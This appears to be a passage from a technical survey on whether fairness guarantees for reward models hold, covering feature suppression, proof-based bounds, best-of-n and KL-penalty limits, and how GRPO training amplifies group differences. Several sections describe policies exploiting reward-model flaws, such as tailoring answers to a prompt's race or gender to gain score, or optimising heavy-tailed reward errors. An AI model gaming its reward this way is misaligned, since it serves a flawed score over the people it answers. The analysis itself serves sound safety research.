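Shinoda and colleagues report that the neurons they selected are mostly in early layers. For each feature, they selected only the 500 neurons with the highest correlations and the 500 with the lowest, so this finding doesn't show where a spread-out signal would be. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the method may work less well when a bias is broadly distributed, and that it is unclear how far the method extends beyond the five chosen features.

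### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1, with 131,072 features per layer. They created 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They picked the ten features most strongly and consistently associated with Markdown and set these to zero whenever the reward model scored a text.

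Six reward models were tested on RM-Bench. The correct response has the richer format in easy pairs, the incorrect response has it in hard pairs, and both have the same format in normal pairs. If format had no effect, a model would be equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, so the difference between these two accuracies measures how much the model depends on format.

For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 83.9% on easy pairs and rose from 47.3% to 56.5% on hard ones, with little change on normal pairs. The difference between easy and hard pairs shrank from 41.6 to 27.4 percentage points. The average difference across all six models shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70% of it remained. Sun and colleagues write that suppressing the features eliminates format-based differences, but their results don't support this. Some of the remaining difference may come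 from length, which also varies between RM-Bench's formats and whose influence the edit may have left in place.

Formatting information can still reach the score by several routes. The researchers edited only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reproduced later activations poorly. They also left special tokens unedited, including any that mark the end of a text. In these models each token can draw on the tokens before it, so an end marker can pick up information from the whole text in the first layer, before any edit, and carry it to the score.

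The edit also changes more than format. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without suppressing any features, moved the score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. If only one of two equally scored responses moved this much, the predicted preference for the one that then scored higher would rise from 50% to between 66% and 76%.

The choice of features also depends on the examples. With 100 pairs instead of 500, only six of the ten selected features were the same, and the gain on hard pairs was 1.4 points instead of 9.2. The researchers also applied the features selected for Skywork's model to a reward model from the Tulu 3 project. The difference between its easy and hard accuracies went from 58.0 points to −8.1, so the model now did better when the wrong response had the richer format. A feature's description can also be misleading.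 One of the Markdown features has an automatic description as a detector of programming terms, although it activates most strongly on symbols for bold and italic text.

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain text from the activations. It reduced all six models to near-random accuracy overall, which they attribute to the mixing of format and content in the activations. The edit also can't remove the information about format, because subtracting the same vector from every activation is reversible.

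### Labelled scores

ArmoRM-8B, which did well on Winogender, seems easier to inspect because its last layer produces 19 labelled scores, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small gating network sets the weight of each one in the final score, based on the prompt.

An analyst can compare the weight vectors that produce the 19 scores to check whether the scores measure different things, but perpendicular vectors can still give closely related scores. If two numbers in the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9, and one score equals the first number while another equals the second, the weight vectors are perpendicular but the scores also have a correlation of 0.9. The analyst can also check whether the safety score ranks safe responses above unsafe ones, but the result depends on the test data. In ordinary preference data, a safer response is often clearer and more helpful too, so a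 score that tracks clarity or helpfulness could also pass this check.

Even if all 19 scores were accurate and ignored the user's gender, the final score could still depend on gender through the gating network. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while response B scores 1 and 3.5. With equal weights, B wins 2.25 to 2.0. If mentioning a woman in the prompt changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, A wins 2.4 to 1.75, and an audit of only the 19 scores would miss the change.

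Ruling out every remaining pathway, in this model or in the edited ones, would require showing that everything outside the inspected parts responds the same way to both members of each matched pair. This is again the two-copy problem, for a network of almost the same size.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can make such a proof easier. In the one-neuron example, the explanation is that the category matters only when x is above 0.98. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this proves that the violation rate is at most 2%. A vaguer explanation, that the category matters only when x is above 0.9, would prove only that the rate is at most 10%.

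Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

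They worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This reduces the problem from 64⁴ sequences to roughly 64³ combinations. Even shorter proofs rely more on an understanding of the network, for example by treating the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number.

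| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The interval bounds were loose because they combined the worst case of each term separately. When two terms depend on the same variable, this can assume two different values for that variable at once. For the correction in the last row, Gross and colleagues move most of the shared variation into one of the terms before bounding them.

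In their experiments on reward models, Shinoda and colleagues set the selected neurons to typical values and measure the effect. Gross and colleagues' proofs instead assume that everything their explanation leaves out takes the values that would harm accuracy most. This gives a valid bound that accounts for every pathway in the network, including those nobody understands.

This caution can make the bound very loose. If 100 errors of 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound on accuracy became useless. They identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel in practice. The build-up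 would probably be much worse in FsfairX, which has 32 layers. The networks Gross and colleagues studied also lack feed-forward layers and normalisation steps, two standard components of language models that they leave to future work.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations from any interpretability method, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. It cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses this approach.

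The same kind of theorem could apply to category-independence. Gross and colleagues bound the average of a performance measure over a stated distribution, and the measure can be any that one chooses. For two copies of a reward model, each scoring one member of a matched pair, the measure could be 1 when the scores agree within a tolerance and 0 when they don't. A lower bound of 95.3% would then prove that the violation rate over that distribution is at most 4.7%.

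Random sampling reaches the same limit, with 95% confidence, after about 63 clean pairs. The proof would have no sampling error and could identify particular inputs on which the scores must agree. But so far, researchers have achieved proofs this tight only on networks nearly a million times smaller than FsfairX, for a task with an exactly defined correct answer.

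## Whether a guarantee survives training against the reward

As a language model (the policy) trains on a reward model's scores, it produces more high-scoring answers, which may have been very rare among the inputs that a tester sampled. A statistical guarantee, such as a limit on the violation rate, holds for the distribution the tester sampled from, but training produces a different one.

### Choosing the best of several answers

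The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

In the one-neuron example, the category affects the score only when x is above 0.98, as it is for 2% of random inputs. Every input in that region outscores every input outside it, so the winner comes from the region whenever at least one candidate does. For n = 64, this happens with probability 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%. If half of the candidates have c = 1, 61% of the winners do.

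The same reasoning also gives an upper bound on how often the winner violates invariance. The winner can violate it only if at least one of the n candidates does. If a fraction p of all candidates violate it, the chance that at least one of the n does is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. With a violation rate of 0.1% and n = 64, the winner therefore violates invariance at most 6.4% of the time.

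The limit applies to any kind of answer, not only to violations. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that an answer y wins when no two answers have the same score. It is F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the probability that a random answer scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. F(y) − F⁻(y) is the original probability of y. Since aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n(a − b) when 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 1, no answer becomes more than n times as likely. A table of bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) leads to the same factor.

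To guarantee a violation rate of at most 0.1% among the winners, the tester must show that the rate among the candidates is below about 0.0016%, which takes about 192,000 clean pairs. The tester could instead test 3,000 winners directly, but the language model would have to write 192,000 answers to produce them.

Repeated selection weakens the bound quickly. If a developer trains the language model to imitate the selected outputs and then chooses the best of 64 again, the violation rate could grow by a factor of up to 64², or 4,096. A rate of 0.1% could then reach 100%.

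Statistical independence, however, can be lost when answers are selected for high reward. Suppose that in category A, every answer scores 1 for half of the prompts and 0 for the other half. In category B, each answer to each prompt scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of the answers in each category score 1, so an adversary can't infer anything about the category from a single score. After best-of-64 selection, half of the winners in A still score 1, but almost all of the winners in B do. The best adversary's accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

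### What a KL penalty allows

With the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and divides it by the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's answers to that prompt. This average is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the average score. So no answer becomes more than

exp((r_max − r̄)/β)

times as likely, where r_max is the highest possible score for that prompt.

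If β is 0.5 and the best answer scores one point above average, the factor is 7.4, and a violation rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.74%. If β is 0.05 instead, the factor is about 485 million. The bound is useless once the factor reaches 1/p. For a violation rate of 0.1%, this happens when the best answer scores 6.9β above average, which is 0.35 points if β is 0.05.

This factor holds only at the exact optimum. After real training, a developer can instead measure the KL divergence of the actual policy. If an event has probability p under the original model and q under the policy, then

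q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

With p = 0.1%, a divergence of 1 nat allows the violation rate q to reach 22%, and 6.9 nats allow it to reach 100%. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.17 nats for n = 64. A tester who knew only this number would have to allow for a violation rate of 56%, compared with 6.4% from the n-fold bound. The KL bound is looser because KL divergence is an average, which can stay small even when a few answers become much more likely.

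The exponential factor also requires the reward to have a highest possible score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. It proves that under such a reward, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero, while its answers are no better than the original model's. To raise the average reward by about c, the policy assigns probability c/t to answers that score above a very high threshold t. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

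The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem to have this problem. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. A search found texts with higher scores, but a model trained to write the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors and note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Bounding the score would also limit the exponential factor, though the factor would still be enormous if β were small.

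### Rewards that are accurate on average

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when accuracy on the training data guarantees a good policy. They consider learned rewards whose average error on the training distribution is at most ε, as a share of the true reward's range. They call a training distribution safe if every policy that is optimal for such a learned reward has a regret below a chosen limit L. Regret is the true reward a policy gives up, on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

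Any distribution that includes every possible input is safe if ε is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the probability of the rarest input. For a single prompt with a million equally likely answers and L = 0.1, their bound requires an average error below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. They also prove that the bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2.

For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's inputs make up less than a fraction ε of the training data. The learned reward can match the true reward everywhere except on those inputs, where it is very high. Its average error is small, but the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward.

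Another theorem by Fluri and colleagues covers RLHF with a KL penalty. It applies if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to write. They give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the bad answer, and β is 0.5. If the learned reward gives that answer 8 points more than any other, the optimal policy writes it 90% of the time. Yet there is an 82% chance that 100,000 training pairs sampled from the original model don't contain it.

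These results apply to categories if we define the true reward as one that ignores the category. The learned reward's error is then its dependence on the category. Even if this dependence is tiny on average across the tested inputs, the policy that maximizes the learned reward may write mostly answers whose scores depend strongly on the category.

This is a worst-case analysis, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. According to the paper's summary, deep learning often does better than the worst case, and the results are weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. The theorems show that average accuracy alone can't guarantee a good policy, but they don't show how often training goes wrong.

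In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) observed a milder version of the problem in practice. When they used a reward model to choose answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their alternative method stops favouring higher scores beyond a certain point. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that penalises candidates the original model was unlikely to write.

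Such methods can also limit violations. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's distance from the original model by C, which is how many times more likely each answer is under the policy than under the original model, averaged over the policy's answers. If the original model's violation rate is p, the policy's rate is at most √(C·p). For C = 64 and p = 0.1%, this limit is about 25%.

### FARO's claims about the trained policy

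*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* makes two claims about policies trained with its rewards. One is a "bounded drift" guarantee that the difference between groups under the trained policy is at most the original model's difference plus √(2·KL). The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). This limit doubles for the difference between two groups because their rates can move in opposite directions.

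A difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out once the KL divergence reaches 0.5 nats. Choosing the best of four answers can already produce 0.64 nats. The paper says the bound ensures that even aggressive fine-tuning can't arbitrarily worsen fairness, but the divergence is large under aggressive fine-tuning. The bound would also be the same for a biased reward.

Even below 0.5 nats, the bound can fail for small groups. Suppose 1% of prompts concern group B, and the original model gives a favourable answer half the time in every group. A policy that almost never gives B a favourable answer, but answers all other prompts as before, has a divergence of about 0.69 nats on B's prompts and 0.007 nats overall. The formula then gives a bound of 0.12 on the difference between group rates, but the actual difference is 0.5. A correct bound would have to use the divergence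 within each group.

The other claim is a transfer theorem. It states that a policy trained with a FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward, up to the slack in FARO's certificate, if both start from the same model and use the same β and preference data. But a small example shows that a reward can satisfy FARO's parity constraint and still produce a less fair policy.

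Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, one technical and one not. Annotators prefer the technical answer 80% of the time for group A and 30% of the time for group B. An ordinary reward model learns these probabilities. The average probability it gives to the preferred answer is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in group A and 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 in group B, so it violates parity by 0.10.

If B makes up a tiny share of the data, the easiest way to satisfy the constraint is to change only B's scores. Lowering B's probability for the technical answer from 0.30 to 0.05 raises B's average to 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.68, which satisfies parity.

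If β = 1 and the original model writes each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives each answer the same probability as the reward model does. The ordinary reward then produces technical answers for 80% of group A's prompts and 30% of group B's. The "fair" reward leaves A at 80% but lowers B to 5%, so the constraint increases the difference between the groups from 50 to 75 percentage points.

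The proof is correct that a larger score difference between two answers to the same prompt leads to a larger difference in their probabilities. But it includes no derivation for the next step, that a reward with a smaller group gap produces a policy with a smaller group gap. FARO's reward gap measures how well the scores match annotators' choices in each group, while the policy's gap concerns which answers each group gets.

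The theorem would hold if the policy's gap were defined as the gap in the reward implied by its probabilities. At the optimum, this implied reward gives the same preference probabilities as the original reward, so the two gaps are equal. But that version doesn't establish how the policy's answers differ between groups. The main experiments don't show whether the guarantee survives training either, because they use the reward to score fixed options or to choose among ten answers, rather than to train a policy.

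### Group differences during reinforcement learning

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues, mostly from Meta, reported what happens to group differences when a policy trains against a fixed reward model. Their dataset has 2,582 prompt pairs. In 1,737 of them, both groups should get the same answer, as when the prompts ask for cooking instructions. In 379, the answers should differ, as when the prompts ask for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, either is acceptable.

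A small language model, Qwen3-4B, was first trained on 10,000 conversations that don't mention people, so that it would start with little bias. It was then trained for 1,000 steps against a Skywork reward model using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that standardises scores within a group of answers to the same prompt, in this case 16.

The reward model scores identical answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentions a white or male person. GRPO cancels this offset because it compares only answers to the same prompt. Answers also score higher under the prompt the language model wrote them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, and GRPO doesn't cancel this smaller bonus. The policy can therefore raise its score by tailoring its answers to the race or gender mentioned in the prompt.

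Before training, the answers written for one group scored almost the same as those written for the other, once the researchers had swapped the demographic words and scored both sets under the same prompt. After ordinary GRPO training, the two sets of scores were clearly different. The reward model hadn't changed, so this comparison, run only before training, would have missed a difference that showed up later.

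The team compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

| Training objective | How it works | Main faults that remained in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts | Inserted demographic phrases, with answers drifting apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages each answer's score under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of commentary on race or gender |
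| Reward Expectation Matching | Penalises a difference between the two groups' average scores, each under its own prompt | Identity or diversity themes for one group, changes in substance |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Makes the same comparison after rewriting the answers and scoring both sets under one prompt | Mostly unrequested commentary or disclaimers |

On prompts that don't mention people, all four scored about the same as ordinary training. Ordinary training ended with the largest difference between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. Three language models judged the open-ended answers and rated ordinary training worst on all four criteria, which included substance and tone. They rated the transformed version of expectation matching highest overall. The judges' agreement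 was only fair after correction for chance, so individual ratings are unreliable, but the comparisons average over many answers.

None of the methods kept the policy as unbiased as it was at the start. They only slowed the growth of group differences.

Response Matching shows how small average differences can add up. One pair of prompts asked about the role of a change management executive, who was male in one prompt and female in the other. The word-by-word probabilities diverged by an average of only 0.007, out of a maximum of 0.69. But the answer about the man described standard management tasks, while the answer about the woman focused on gender inclusion and credited women with "stronger empathy".

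The researchers also trained policies on a mixture of prompts, including some where the groups should get different answers, and applied the new objectives only to pairs that should get the same one. The judges' ratings of answers that should differ fell under ordinary training but stayed near their starting level under the two objectives tested, Reward Symmetrization and the transformed version of expectation matching. However, the transformed version was less accurate than the other two methods on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, so part of its success on equal treatment may come from a general tendency not to distinguish between groups. In this mixed training, the difference on DiscrimEval grew to the same level under all three methods.

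### Retesting after each round

A developer can repeat the tests on the policy's current answers instead of relying on a bound from before training. This handles the change of distribution well, because a fresh random sample gives a valid estimate of the violation rate for the policy that produced it, without assuming anything about how far training has moved the policy.

Repeated testing during training is manageable for a few categories. Demir and colleagues evaluated their policies every 100 steps, or ten times in each run. To rule out a violation rate of 0.1% at all ten points, with a total risk of error of 5%, a tester needs about 5,300 clean pairs each time, or 53,000 in total. Keeping the same total risk across 19 categories takes about 1.6 million pairs. Each test also needs new answers from the policy, a valid counterpart for every answer, and new adversaries, since old ones may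 miss a dependence that appears only in the new answers.

Retesting leaves the training steps between tests uncovered. If a test bounds the violation rate at 0.1% and the policy then moves by only 0.01 nats, the bound rises to 0.8%. More frequent tests would help but require more resources. A developer who finds a violation and changes the reward model has to start testing again, because the new reward will push the policy towards different answers.

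The choice of test also matters. Ordinary GRPO training appeared to make the policy less biased on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, while its open-ended answers got worse on every criterion. A developer who reran only BBQ after each round would have seen no reason to stop training.

Finally, retesting can't provide a guarantee in advance. Many developers download open reward models and train their own policies with them. The publisher of a reward model can't test the answers of policies that don't exist yet, so a guarantee published with the model would have to hold for distributions of answers that nobody has sampled.

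### Guarantees for every distribution

Averaging the scores of a text and its swapped version gives a guarantee that survives training against the reward. The proof doesn't depend on how often any text occurs, so it holds for whatever a policy writes, as long as swapping twice restores the original text. Hiding "he" and "she" from the reward model works the same way. A formal proof about a network's weights also remains valid, but only for its stated set of inputs, and a policy may learn to write texts outside that set.

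Exact invariance also makes the KL-regularised optimal policy symmetric if the original model is. Let x be a prompt about a woman, x′ the same prompt about a man, and τ the swap. If an answer y to x always gets the same score as τ(y) does for x′, the optimum multiplies the original probabilities of both answers by the same exp(r/β). If the original model treats the two prompts symmetrically, the normalising averages are equal too, so y and τ(y) end up equally likely. This is true for every β, however far the policy moves.

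Symmetry still permits some unwanted behaviour. For example, a policy could add a paragraph about being a woman to every answer for women and one about being a man to every answer for men. Demir and colleagues found much unrequested commentary after training with Reward Symmetrization, and suggest that such commentary scores well under both prompts.

The original model may also treat the groups differently, and training with an invariant reward can enlarge that difference. Suppose the original model recommends a technical career to 1% of women and 5% of men with the same interests. If an exactly invariant reward model gives this recommendation one point more than any other for both groups, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the recommendation's odds by 7.4 for both. The trained policy then recommends a technical career to 7% of women and 28% of men.
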